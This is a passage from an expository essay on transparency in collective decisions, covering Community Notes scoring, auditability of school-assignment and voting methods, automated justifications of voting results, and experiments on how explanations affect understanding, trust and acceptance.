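X's software estimates raters' viewpoints from the pattern of their ratings, without asking for their politics, and places people who like the same notes close together. If only raters at one end like a note, the last term accounts for most of its popularity and its helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when raters at both ends like the note, because viewpoint cannot explain those ratings. Notes that score above a set threshold and pass some further checks appear beneath the post.

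X shows a note only if it wins agreement across a divide, which makes it hard for a crowd of like-minded supporters to force one through. This rule reflects X's value judgment that such agreement matters more than the number of people who find a note helpful. As a result, an accurate note that one side dislikes may never appear.

Blocking a note may be easier than promoting one, since withholding one side's agreement can be enough. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the algorithm on simulated raters. The algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes even without an attack, and bad-faith raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Simulations can reveal this weakness but cannot establish how often anyone exploits it.

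The search for agreement is also slow. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the 1.76 million notes it examined had never appeared publicly. For those that did, the average wait had fallen from over 100 days in 2022 to about 14 days in 2025. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a note cuts later reposts by nearly half, but cuts reposts over a post's whole life by only a little more than a tenth, because so much of the sharing happens before the note arrives.

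Keeping the scoring rule secret would not shorten this delay, which comes from waiting for enough raters on different sides to agree. It might make targeted suppression harder, since attackers would have to work out the rule by trial and error. But it would also have made the system's faults much harder for outsiders to measure. Truong and colleagues could test the algorithm because X had published it, and anyone can use the public ratings to count the notes that never appeared. Those who find a fault still depend on X to correct it, because only X decides which version of the code to run.

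### Who gains from discretion

When a group has no stated method, the chair who announces its decisions gains most, because the chair can look at the ballots and then pick a rule that gives the result they want. Baum describes a similar opportunity for designers, who can choose whichever defensible option will probably produce the result they want, and so select "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". People who must publish the method before they see the ballots can still choose it out of self-interest, but they have to guess which method will serve them, and they cannot change it if they guess wrong.

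People close to the decision-maker also gain when the method is unstated. A long-serving committee member learns which arguments persuade the chair and which phrases signal strong support, while a newcomer has to guess. Patients who know a doctor can find out how a hospital really allocates its beds. Calabresi and Bobbitt's case for concealment depends on the public not seeing how such choices are made, but some of the public usually can.

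Discretion can also protect the less powerful. Nguyen accepts that voters have good reason to watch political leaders closely, but points out that the watchers are sometimes the stronger party. A publicly funded support programme for LGBTQ+ people may have to justify itself to a hostile public, and a small humanities department to trustees who care mainly about profit. The programme's staff and clients may share an understanding from experience that outsiders lack and don't want to gain. If the staff have to defend each decision in terms that hostile outsiders accept, they may stop doing what their clients most need.

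Such a programme can protect its clients without keeping its method secret. If it has too few counselling places, it could publish the rule that the most urgent cases come first, keep each assessment confidential, and let an experienced counsellor from another programme review disputed assessments. Hostile outsiders would learn almost nothing about the clients, but a client who was turned away would know which rule the programme had applied and whom to ask for a review. The client could know neither if the staff had simply used their discretion.

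## Whether outsiders can check that a published method was followed

A client whom the counselling programme turns away knows the published rule and how urgent their own case is, but can't tell whether the staff followed the rule because other clients' assessments are confidential. Similarly, voters know the method, their own ballot and the announced result, but rarely see anyone else's ballot. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) measures how serious this problem is for different methods by counting how many people would have to pool their information to prove a result false.

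### The auditability index

A deviation, in Grigoryan and Möller's terms, is any outcome other than the one the method gives for the actual ballots, whether it comes from fraud or from an honest mistake. A group of participants detects a deviation if what its members received is impossible under the method, given their own ballots and whatever everyone else might have submitted. For a method φ and a profile θ, the auditability index is:

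index(φ, θ) = max { min { |G| : G detects ω } : ω ≠ φ(θ) }

Here φ(θ) is the correct outcome, ω is a false one, and |G| is the number of people in group G. For each false outcome, we find the smallest group that can detect it. The index is the largest of these sizes, so it describes the false outcome that is hardest to detect. The worst-case index is the highest value the index takes on any profile. With N participants it lies between 1 and N, and a low number means the method is easy to audit.

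Suppose five voters choose between x and y by majority rule. Option x gets three votes and y gets two, but the chair announces that y won. Together, the three x voters can prove this false, because three votes are a majority however the other two people voted. If one x voter stays away, the remaining four voters can't prove it, because their ballots are tied and the fifth voter might have chosen y. The index is therefore three. For any odd number of voters N, the index of majority rule is (N + 1)/2, so with 1,001 voters it is 501.

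Grigoryan and Möller measure how hard a voting rule is to audit by how many voters must, in the worst case, pool what they know to detect a wrong result. They show that for two options, no rule that treats voters equally and allows either option to win needs fewer voters than majority rule. A dictatorship needs only one, since the dictator always knows what the result should have been. Making a rule easier to audit can therefore conflict with giving voters an equal say.

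The worst case can also hide large differences between profiles. Suppose a club admits a new member only if nobody objects. If the officers admit a candidate despite an objection, the objector alone can prove that they broke the rule. But if nobody objects and the officers claim that someone did, every member has to come forward to prove them wrong.

Methods for more than two options can be much harder to audit than majority rule. Suppose the officers of the society that elected d by the Borda count, with 136 points to e's 134, had instead announced e as the winner. Even if 53 of the 55 members compared their rankings, they could not prove the announcement false, because the other two might have ranked e first and d last. Anyone with all the ballots could prove it false without help.

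Members of the group can also prove something to one another more easily than to outsiders. If the ballot is secret, the three people who voted for x have only one another's word for how they voted, and a court would have only their word.

### Two ways to assign school places

Some of the sharpest contrasts that Grigoryan and Möller find are between methods for assigning children to schools. Families rank the schools, and each school has a priority order of applicants, which may depend on a lottery. Two common methods use this information differently:

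- Immediate Acceptance: each school first considers only the applicants who ranked it first, and fills its places with those who have the highest priority. These places are final. Any places left go to unplaced applicants who ranked the school second, then third, and so on.
- Deferred Acceptance: applicants start with their first choice, but schools hold places for them only provisionally. A rejected applicant applies to their next choice, and that school may drop someone with lower priority to make room. The places become final when there are no more rejections.

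Suppose three applicants want places at three schools with one place each:

| Applicant | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | North, South, East |
| Ben | South, North, East |
| Cleo | East, North, South |

North's priority order is Ben, Cleo, Ana, and South's is Ana, Cleo, Ben. Both methods give all three applicants their first choice. But suppose the district sends Ana to South and Ben to North.

Under Immediate Acceptance, Ana and Ben can prove that this is wrong. Ana ranked North first and Ben ranked it second, so North could not have rejected Ana and admitted Ben. More generally, whenever the district departs from Immediate Acceptance, some applicant misses a place that went to someone who ranked the school lower, or who ranked it the same and had lower priority. Those two people can expose the error, so the worst-case index is two.

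Under Deferred Acceptance, Ana and Ben cannot rule out the swap, because Cleo might have ranked North first and East second. In that case, North would have held Cleo and rejected Ana. Ana would then have applied to South and displaced Ben. Ben would have applied to North and displaced Cleo, who would have ended up at East. Only Cleo can show that this did not happen. Grigoryan and Möller extend the example to any number of applicants. With 1,000 families, any family left out of the comparison might have set off such a chain, so all 1,000 would have to compare their information.

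Many abuses of Deferred Acceptance are easier to detect than this swap. If North had rejected Ana in favour of a student with lower priority there, she and that student could together have proved the error. The swap is hard to detect because Ben has the highest priority at North and Ana has the highest at South, so neither has taken a place from someone with higher priority.

A small group can show that the method was not followed only if its members are willing to cooperate. In the majority vote, the false result had harmed all three people whose evidence was needed, so they had reason to come forward. In a school district, one of the two children whose evidence is needed may be the one who improperly received the place, and that child's family has a strong reason to keep quiet.

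Even so, it matters for partial checks whether detecting a deviation takes two people's applications or everyone's. An auditor who examines a random half of the applications has about a one-in-four chance of seeing both applications from a particular pair. Some deviations from Deferred Acceptance can be detected only with every application, so even an auditor who saw 99% of them would miss those deviations.

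Grigoryan and Möller apply the same reasoning to participants who hear about one another's applications. Suppose 1,000 families know an average of three others each, chosen at random, and pass on what they learn. About 94% of them will belong to one connected network, so any two families have roughly an 88% chance of both being in it. But about 50 families will know nobody, so all 1,000 will almost never be able to pool their information.

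Publishing more data can still leave mistakes hard to detect. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* describes revealing thresholds as a natural way to audit an allocation. A school's threshold might be the lowest priority score that won a place, so a rejected family could check that their child scored below it. But if the district has made a mistake, the threshold may be wrong too. Grigoryan and Möller show that Deferred Acceptance can still have an index of N when everyone knows all the rankings, placements and thresholds.

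Suppose Cleo's published ranking is North, South, East. Ben has the highest priority at North, Ana has the highest at South, and Cleo has the lowest at both. The correct result still sends Ana to North and Ben to South. If the district swaps them, Ana and Ben cannot rule out that Cleo had higher priority than Ana at North, which would have produced the same chain of rejections. They would also need Cleo's priority score, but applicants in New York City know only their own lottery numbers.

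### What a district gives up for an easier audit

An important advantage of Deferred Acceptance is that families cannot gain by misreporting their rankings, as they can under Immediate Acceptance. For example, if the original priorities hold but Cleo ranks North first, then under Immediate Acceptance North immediately accepts Cleo and rejects Ana, and South immediately accepts Ben. Ana ends up at East, although she has the highest priority at South. She could have had a place at South by ranking it first. Under Deferred Acceptance she would get South anyway, so she loses nothing by ranking North first.

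Since the early 2000s, many American school districts have replaced Immediate Acceptance with Deferred Acceptance, possibly because families who rank schools honestly under Immediate Acceptance may do worse than those who rank strategically. Boston, New York City and Chicago are among the districts that now use Deferred Acceptance, while Seattle, Minneapolis and Miami-Dade use Immediate Acceptance. A district that values easy audits has a reason to prefer Immediate Acceptance despite the disadvantage to honest families. How much weight to give each concern is a value judgment that facts about the two methods can't settle.

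Some methods, including ones used in China, fall between Immediate Acceptance and Deferred Acceptance. They hold places provisionally while applicants work through a block of choices, then make those places final and move on to the next block. Blocks of one choice give Immediate Acceptance, and a single block of all choices gives Deferred Acceptance. Grigoryan and Möller prove that blocks of just two choices raise the worst-case index from two to N, so there is no gradual compromise between the two methods.

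Auctions present a similar choice. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The winner knows if the seller charges the wrong amount, and if the seller picks the wrong winner, that person and the highest bidder can prove it by comparing bids. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the bids are 100, 70 and 50, and the seller charges the winner 90 instead of 70. The winner cannot detect the overcharge without seeing the other bids, because someone might have bid 90. But bidders in a second-price auction can safely bid what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. In a first-price auction, they have a reason to bid less than that.

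A method can be easy to audit without giving applicants a reason to misreport their preferences. Serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose one at a time in a known order, meets both conditions, and *Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) shows that its index is two. But it uses the same order for every school, so a district could not give a child priority only at the school an older sibling attends.

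Sometimes a group can make audits easier by changing the order of its steps. Suppose a college has 100 places and reserves 20 for low-income applicants. If it fills the reserved places first and then opens the other 80 to everyone, 22 applicants are always enough to expose a deviation. If it fills the 80 open places first, exposing some deviations takes at least 81 applicants. Filling the open places first usually admits more low-income applicants, because those with high priority do not use up reserved places. But the college could achieve the same balance with an easier audit by filling the reserved places first and reserving more of them.

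### Checking a result with one comparison

*Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Ünver, 2022) uses a different definition of auditability, which limits how much each person has to reveal instead of how many people have to reveal it. A method is auditable in this sense if a critic can refute any false result by naming one rival option and learning only how each participant ranks it against the announced winner. More formally, if the method selects x for one set of rankings, it must not select y for any other set in which each participant's preference between x and y is the same.

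Plurality fails this test. Suppose that three voters each have a different first choice among x, y and z, and that the tie-break elects x. The voter whose first choice is y ranks z second. If that voter moves z to the top, z wins by two votes to one. The winner changes from x to z even though no voter has changed how they rank x against z. A critic who knows only those rankings therefore cannot tell whether x or z should have won.

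The Borda count fails too. In the earlier example with 15 voters, the winner changed from z to x when one voter moved y and w in their ranking, although no voter changed their preference between x and z.

Electing the Condorcet winner passes the test if there always is one, for example because everyone's preferences fit a common ordering of the options along a line. If officials at York College used this method and announced d, a critic could point out that e beats d by 28 to 27. But when majorities form a cycle, every option loses to some other option, so a critic could make the same objection to any winner.

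Pycia and Ünver describe auditability as effectively Arrow's independence condition, restricted to comparisons with the winner. A method is Pareto efficient if it never selects an option when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. They prove that a method is both auditable and Pareto efficient if and only if it always selects the top option in some social ranking that satisfies Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions. The ranking may leave options below the top one uncompared with each other.

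Pycia and Ünver value this kind of audit partly because participants reveal one comparison and keep the rest of their rankings private. But supporters of the Borda count already reject independence, and requiring methods to be auditable in this sense would exclude the Borda count however openly a group used it. Choosing a standard of audit can therefore involve the same value judgments as choosing a method.

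### What an official audit found in Chicago

Official auditors can avoid many of these difficulties by examining every record in confidence. In 2018, the inspector general of Chicago's public schools reported on more than 18,200 elementary admissions for the 2016–17 school year. According to WTTW News, nearly 6,900 of them, or 38%, failed the audit. Education Week (2018) reported that an estimated 93% of the 421 schools had at least one failure and that close to two-thirds had at least ten.

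The inspector general's staff interviewed the principals of 30 schools that together had more than 500 failures. According to passages of the report that Grigoryan and Möller quote, many principals did not know all the admission rules, which were scattered across several places. Others knowingly broke them. Several screened out applicants for reasons such as poor attendance, and many schools gave improper preference to groups such as the children of district employees.

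The total shows how much can go wrong without families being able to see the pattern. It isn't a count of children who took places that should have gone to others, because some failures may have been paperwork mistakes. It also doesn't measure how well families could have audited Deferred Acceptance, since many of these schools had bypassed the admission rules altogether. Putting all the rules in one document might have helped the principals who didn't know them, but would have done little to stop those who chose to break them.

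Outsiders sometimes notice errors that officials miss. In 2020, Boston's school district wrongly barred many students from applying to its selective exam schools, and later blamed a breakdown in internal communication. Grigoryan and Möller note that a student's tutor discovered the error, not the district's internal audit. A student wrongly declared ineligible may need only the rules and their own records to prove it, but a student who loses a place to someone else usually needs that person's records too to prove a mistake.

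### A correct result with a false account of the method

Even someone who has every ballot cannot always tell which method a group used. The ballots and the result can rule out methods that would have elected someone else, but several methods may elect the same person. Abramowitz and Mattei argue that whether it matters which one the officials applied depends on what the person examining the decision cares about.

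They divide a decision into the ballots, the rule and the outcome, and use "axiom" more broadly than most theorists, for any requirement that a decision may meet or violate. A decision is transparent to a person if they have enough information to tell whether it meets their axiom. People with different requirements therefore need different information:

| What the person requires | What they need to know |
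|---|---|
| At least half the members must vote | The ballots |
| The winner must belong to a particular party | The result |
| The winner must have the highest Borda score | The ballots and the result |
| The group must use the Borda count | The method |
| The group must use unanimity if Carl votes, and majority rule otherwise | The ballots and the method |

The third and fourth requirements differ because a group can elect the Borda winner without using the Borda count. Abramowitz and Mattei illustrate this with Black's rule, which uses Borda scores only if there is no Condorcet winner. When there is none, officials might tell members that they used the Borda count. That explanation would be false even though the winner has the highest Borda score, because the group used Black's rule.

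The example of 60 voters comparing three crime policies shows the difference this makes. Majorities preferred hiring police (a) to longer sentences (b), longer sentences to training for ex-convicts (c), and training to hiring police. These majorities form a cycle, so Black's rule selects the Borda winner, b, which has 69 points to 58 for a and 53 for c.

At least 17 voters must have ranked the policies b, c, a, since 42 preferred b to c and 35 preferred c to a. Suppose that six of these 17 had swapped their last two choices. Policy a would then have beaten c by 31 to 29 as well as beating b, so Black's rule would have selected it. Under the Borda count, b would still have won, with 69 points to 64 for a. Anyone who believed the officials would wrongly think that those six voters could not have changed the result by swapping a and c.

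Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception, because a false account of the rule implies something false about what would have happened with other ballots. The group did not use the Borda count, so the deception is material to someone who requires that method, but not to someone who requires only that the Borda winner should win. Officials may not intend to mislead anyone, and may think of "the Borda count" as a convenient name for the part of the rule that decided the case.

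A related problem, the decision-evaluation paradox, arises when a group uses a requirement to make decisions and then checks those decisions against it. Suppose a committee's majority will want either to spend money or to save it. If the majority wants to spend, the requirement accepts only spending by the rule "always spend". If the majority wants to save, it accepts only saving by the rule "always save". The committee can follow this requirement because it determines what to do in each case. But a committee that spends when most members want to spend, and saves when most want to save, is using majority rule. The requirement accepts neither decision when it is made by majority rule, so every decision the committee makes this way violates the requirement.

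This example is artificial, but the same thing happens with the instruction "use Copeland's method if there is a Condorcet winner, and the Borda count otherwise". Copeland's method elects the option that wins the most one-to-one contests. A group that follows the instruction is always using Black's rule, never Copeland's method or the Borda count, so a member who takes the instruction literally will find that no decision satisfies it. The same paradox can arise in voting by axioms when different principles decide different cases.

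Abramowitz and Mattei prove that the paradox does not arise if a requirement concerns only the rule, or only whether the outcome suits the ballots. A group can often avoid the problem by stating the whole rule and naming the part that determined the outcome. For example, officials could explain that they used Black's rule and that the Borda scores determined the result because there was no Condorcet winner.

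Members may discover a false account by comparing explanations or following several decisions. If officials tell one member that they used the Borda count and another that they used Condorcet's test, both accounts may fit the same ballots, but they cannot both fully describe the rule. A later vote in which the two methods give different results would also show that at least one account was false.

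### What to release, and what to keep private

How much a group needs to release depends on which of the three kinds of audit it wants to allow:

| Audit | What the auditor needs | Main risk to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Of the count | The original ballots and the official records of them | Someone may link a ballot to a voter |
| Of whether the group followed the stated method | The complete rule, fixed before the vote, with every ballot and the result | An unusual ranking may identify a voter |
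| Of the method's values | The complete rule, preferably as software that outsiders can run | None if they use invented ballots |

Outsiders auditing a method's values do not need real ballots to find out whether extra support can ever harm a candidate. They can construct a set of hypothetical ballots in which it does, or prove that no such set exists. They can also use real ballots to see how often a possible flaw affects actual decisions.

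Publishing ballots so that outsiders can check the count makes it harder to keep votes secret, even with voters' names removed. With 12 candidates, there are almost 40 million ways to order the 11 below first place, so a vote buyer could tell each voter to put a particular candidate first and the rest in an unusual order, then look for those rankings in the published file. In a small committee, members may recognise one another's ballots from the opinions they express.

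Outsiders can sometimes check a result from vote totals, without seeing individual ballots. If everyone submits a complete ranking, the vote totals from all the one-to-one contests determine the Borda scores, the Condorcet winner and the Kemeny ranking, so a society that uses one of these methods could publish those totals and keep the individual rankings private. Plurality requires only the first-choice totals. Successive elimination requires more detail, because auditors have to know where each eliminated candidate's votes go next. Outsiders who see only totals must trust whoever added them up, so an independent person should check the totals against the ballots.

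School admissions involve more sensitive information than most votes, since a child's priority may depend on family circumstances. A district could publish its complete rules and thresholds, give each family its own priority scores, and let an independent auditor see all the records in confidence. The auditor could then expose any departure from the stated method without the families' help, even under Deferred Acceptance, but the families would have to trust the auditor to look for departures and report them. Grigoryan and Möller also mention cryptographic protocols, which can make a process more transparent without revealing private information, though a district may find them impractical.

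## Whether explanations help people understand, accept or challenge an outcome

A voter who recomputes an election and gets the official totals knows that the officials followed the rule, but may still want to know why this result is the right one. A good answer could help that voter in several ways, and most experiments on explanations measure only one or two of them:

| Outcome | What a researcher could measure |
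|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether people can predict a result or spot a wrong one |
| Trust | Whether people believe that the method is reliable |
| Acceptance | Whether people are willing to live with a result |
| Successful challenge | Whether someone who objects gets the decision or the method changed |

Success on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on the others, because people can trust a method they don't understand, or understand a method well enough to reject its results.

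### From shared principles to a result

Specialists usually state their arguments for a voting rule in abstract terms. Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, try to make these arguments accessible to everyone else by applying them to the ballots that people have just cast. In their example, two voters rank three options a, b, c and a third ranks them c, b, a. The Borda count elects a, with four points to three for b and two for c. An official could justify the result in three steps:

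1. Consider the first voter alone. This voter likes a best, so a should win.
2. Consider the other two voters alone. Their rankings are exact opposites, so all three options should tie.
3. Put the two groups together. The tie leaves the decision to the first voter, so a should win.

Each step applies one axiom. Faithfulness requires that a lone voter's first choice wins. Cancellation requires all options to tie when every one-to-one contest is a tie. Reinforcement requires that if two groups have any winners in common, exactly those options win when the groups vote together. The voters need only agree to three claims about three people. They don't have to follow the Borda arithmetic or accept these axioms for every possible election.

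Anyone who disagrees can point to the step they reject. Option b would win under veto because it is the only one that nobody ranks last. A supporter of veto will object to the second step, because two people with opposite tastes could settle on b, which both put in the middle. The official and the objector then know they disagree about the value of compromise, not about the count.

Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, define a justification as a set of axioms and an explanation of how they lead to the result. The axioms must come from a list that the audience accepts. The explanation must apply them to particular ballots, rule out every other result and contain no unnecessary steps. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the axioms at once, because people could derive any result they liked from axioms that contradict each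 other.

Boixel and Endriss imagine a professional society whose members distrust a voting rule that most of them did not help choose. The election committee publishes the anonymised ballots so that anyone can check the count, and adds a justification of the result. The committee can base this justification on whichever axioms members are likely to find convincing, even if the society adopted the rule for unrelated reasons. It could also publish several justifications to persuade more people, although Abramowitz and Mattei warn that giving different people different accounts of one decision can mislead them about the rule.

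### Opposite results from the same ballots

A single set of axioms cannot justify two different results for the same ballots. Some voting rule satisfies all the axioms and gives only one result, so any valid argument from the axioms must reach that result. Different sets can justify different results, and Cailloux and Endriss give an example with five voters, three of whom rank the options a, b, c and two b, c, a.

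The justification for a takes one step. Option a beats both of its rivals by three votes to two, and a Condorcet winner should win. The Borda count elects b instead, by seven points to six, and a justification for b might run like this:

1. Add four imaginary voters, two with the ranking c, a, b and two with the ranking b, a, c. These rankings are opposites, so the four voters tie among themselves and should not affect the result.
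2. Of the nine voters, six now form two complete rotations of a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each rotation is also a tie, so remove all six.
3. One voter with the ranking a, b, c and two with the ranking b, a, c remain. The first of these and one of the others disagree only about a and b, so between them those two options tie. The last voter prefers b, so b should win.

Supporters of Condorcet's test will reject the second step for the reason Risse gave against Saari, that removing a rotation takes away more votes on one side of a contest than on the other. The principle that a Condorcet winner should always win will be rejected by supporters of the Borda count. Both justifications are logically valid, so a group that publishes only one has shown that its own result is defensible, but hasn't ruled out a defense of the other result.

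Concrete ballots can also be used to argue against a principle. Cailloux and Endriss use a profile based on an argument by the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn, with 101 voters and nine options. Option w beats each of the others by 51 votes to 50, so it is the Condorcet winner. But nobody ranks w first, while 50 voters rank option a first and everyone ranks it in the top five. Anyone who thinks a should win has to give up the principle that a Condorcet winner should always win. This example is more useful in an argument than another defence of the Borda count, because it tests the other side's axiom on a case where the axiom looks weak.

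Such conflicts may be less common in very small votes. Boixel and Endriss used seven axioms to look for justifications in all 216 profiles with three voters and three options. Of these, 204 have a Condorcet winner, which the Condorcet axiom justifies immediately. Without that axiom, the other six still justified the same winner in 168 profiles, and they never found a justification for a different single winner. In the remaining 12 profiles, majorities form a cycle, and treating voters and options equally justifies a three-way tie.

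This agreement depends partly on what Boixel and Endriss allowed in a justification. In 18 of the profiles, the Borda count produces a tie between the Condorcet winner and another option, and the software could not justify that tie because it could not add imaginary voters. They consider this restriction reasonable when the explanation is for people. Their list also had no axioms that would support veto, which elects b in the first example. Whoever chooses the acceptable axioms therefore has some control over which results anyone can justify.

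### How long a justification has to be

A justification is of little use if it is too long for people to read. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) proved in *Explainable Voting* that any Borda result with m options has a justification of at most a fixed multiple of m² steps. They also proved that, with axioms like the ones above, almost every profile needs a number of steps of this order, so searching harder will not usually turn up a much shorter justification.

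The length grows this quickly because the Borda result depends on the margins in all the one-to-one contests, and m options have m(m − 1)/2 contests. Five options have 10, ten have 45, and 300 have 44,850. These figures show how the length grows, not the exact number of steps. The justification has to build an imaginary electorate with the same margins from simple groups whose results are obvious, such as rotations. The number of voters makes much less difference. The justification for the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, with thousands of voters, was barely longer than one for eight voters.

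Peters and colleagues consider this length reasonable for choosing a restaurant or an award winner from a shortlist. They call it a "nonstarter" for a food charity that uses the Borda count to choose among hundreds of organisations. Justifying a result under plurality or approval voting takes only about m steps, so a group with many options might prefer one of those methods if it wants to give such justifications. A different set of axioms might allow shorter justifications of Borda results.

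The number of steps is an imperfect guide to how easy a justification is to follow. The eight-voter example has only four options, and its justification takes up less than a page. But the reader has to imagine 16 copies of every voter, 128 in all, and compare them with another imaginary electorate of 56 whose votes balance in the same way for every pair of options. Someone used to mathematical proofs can check this in a few minutes. Many voters would probably have to take it on trust, which defeats much of the purpose of giving them a justification.

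The NeurIPS summary of the reviews, *Explainable Voting* (2020), raises a simpler alternative in which officials could list some reasonable axioms that the Borda count satisfies and then show the score totals. The society that elected d disclosed both. Peters and colleagues object that tracing a calculation lets voters verify it but doesn't give them confidence that the decision is good. But voters need the totals to check the count, and those who already accept the Borda count may want nothing more.

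Losing voters may want to know why their option lost. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) criticises earlier methods for explaining only why an option won, and uses the results of one-to-one contests to explain why another lost. In the society's election, a supporter of e knows that d had the most points, but wants to know how e could lose after beating every rival one-to-one. The reason is that d beat c by a wide margin, which the totals alone don't show.

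Boixel and Endriss's early software took between 5 and 30 minutes to compute a justification for three voters and three options. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, later developed a method that they describe as efficient enough for decisions of practical interest. Faster computation does not show that the justifications help readers. In his 2024 lecture slides, *Explainability in Social Choice*, Endriss asked what makes an explanation convincing or understandable and answered, "We don't really know (yet)."

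### Explanations that did not improve understanding

One of the more direct tests of understanding had a disappointing result. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 271 people, who read about groups of five choosing a restaurant. In every group, one member's tastes differed from those of the other four. Participants saw each member's ratings of ten restaurants, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the restaurant that the software recommended. The software used one of three methods:

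- the highest total rating
- the highest minimum rating, known as least misery
- the largest number of ratings above 3

Some participants received no explanation, some a single sentence, and some a sentence with a bar chart. They then completed six tasks that tested whether they could predict a recommendation, identify a change that would alter it, and recognise a wrong one. They also rated their own understanding. Neither kind of explanation improved their performance or their sense of understanding, but the method the software used affected both.

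These tasks matter because someone who cannot recognise a wrong result will struggle to challenge it. But the trial tested very short explanations. For least misery, participants read one sentence saying that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant, which gives the aim of the method but not how to apply it. A worked example might have helped more. The trial also cannot show how people would respond to the step-by-step justifications above. It does suggest that a group that wants its members to understand its decisions should consider how easy a method is to understand when choosing one, as Baujard did in Normandy, and not rely on a short explanation afterwards.

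### When more information reduced trust

René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) reports an experiment on trust with 103 students in an online course. The students marked one another's work, and software adjusted the marks to correct for biased or unreliable markers. One group saw only their final grade, a second also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw the original marks as well.

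Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation. Seeing the original marks as well removed this benefit. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally whatever they saw.

A student needs the original marks to question an adjustment. If three classmates gave an essay high marks and the software lowered the grade, the student has some reason for doubt, even if the software was right. A loss of trust is a bad result only if the system deserved the trust. The experiment didn't measure that, so it doesn't show that organisers should explain only a little.

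### What makes people accept a result

Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, tested explanations on people whose first choice had lost a vote. Each of the 465 participants played one of 29 voters choosing the best of three cereal brands from a distant country. Each received a ranking of the brands and a cash bonus that was larger the higher the winner stood in that ranking. Participants saw everyone's votes and the winner, but not the voting rule, and rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with the result and how much they accepted it.

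Suryanarayana and colleagues compared ratings with and without explanations. Some explanations were reasons that other people had written and a further group had picked as the most convincing. Software produced the rest from six measures, including first places, last places, Borda scores and one-to-one contests. Explanations increased satisfaction and acceptance when the winner was the participant's least favourite brand. The two kinds were about equally good at increasing satisfaction and acceptance, but the software's explanations did more to reduce the belief that another brand should have won.

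The software achieved this by discarding every measure on which another brand did better than the winner before it wrote an explanation. The experiment also used some sets of votes twice, with a different winner each time. In one of these pairs, the first winner led only on first places, and the second led on the other five measures. The software could recommend either brand to the losers, and if it recommended the first, it would mention only the first places.

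Higher acceptance is therefore not evidence of a better decision. An official could use such software to defend either brand from the same votes, even though both cannot be the right choice by a single standard. Participants could have worked out the missing measures from the table of votes, but someone who sees only the explanation could not. A fairer explanation would also report the measures on which the winner lost, as the society did when it conceded that e had beaten d. It might persuade fewer people, but those who disagreed could use these measures to challenge the outcome.

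Officials may not need to open their meetings to gain acceptance. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), the political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and three colleagues asked people to judge fictional accounts of decision-making in schools. Openness made people more willing to accept the procedure, but decision-makers who met in private and carefully justified their decision afterwards often gained as much acceptance as those who met in public. Public meetings did better only when the participants behaved much as theorists of deliberative democracy would like, listening to one another and arguing on the merits. The finding supports Nguyen's suggestion that experts can sometimes deliberate in private, but it doesn't show whether the justifications matched the actual reasons for the decisions.

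An explanation can also make a decision harder to accept if it reveals a taboo trade-off, such as one between a child's life and a hospital's budget.

People who have taken part in a decision describe their acceptance in more varied ways than a rating scale can record. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports on participants who gave interviews, voted or did both. Their willingness to abide by a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. Yet one participant's sense of having a voice depended on getting the result they wanted. Another, a self-described "rule follower", would go along with a decision because there was no choice. That person might give the same rating on a scale from 1 to 5 as someone who was convinced by the reasons.

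### Whether the method itself affects legitimacy

People may also accept a result because they like the method that produced it. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) asked 400 Americans what a divided committee of ten should conclude. In one story, an expert warns of a flu pandemic, and the committee has to decide whether the government should stock up on medicines. Six members believe the expert is independent, and four believe the expert has a financial interest in the medicines. The committee can follow the majority and recommend stocking up, or declare itself undecided to avoid adopting a view that any member rejects.

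Across six stories per person, 64% of answers followed the majority. Participants were less willing to follow the majority when the committee split six to four than when it split nine to one, and when the conclusion would harm a particular person, for example by banning a footballer (59%, compared with 68% for the other stories).

Theorists had argued that the more cautious principle would appeal to people when every member has to defend the decision in public. Awad and colleagues found no clear sign of this, even when they told participants that all members would share the blame for a mistake. Findings like these can help a group guess which axioms its audience will accept as the basis for a justification. But more than a third of the answers disagreed with the majority, and a principle that most people favour may still be unfair to the person the decision harms.

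In *How voting rules impact legitimacy* (2024), Hausladen and colleagues compared four voting methods in a preregistered experiment with 120 people. Participants used majority voting, range voting, a modified Borda count and a form of approval voting that also allows votes against an option. They voted on colours and on policies related to COVID-19, then rated the legitimacy of each method. On the political questions, people with clear preferences considered the more expressive methods more legitimate than majority voting. These methods also had an advantage when opinion was highly polarised. The method people consider most legitimate for one decision may therefore not suit the next.

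Much of the recent work concerns participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. The usual method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares instead divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

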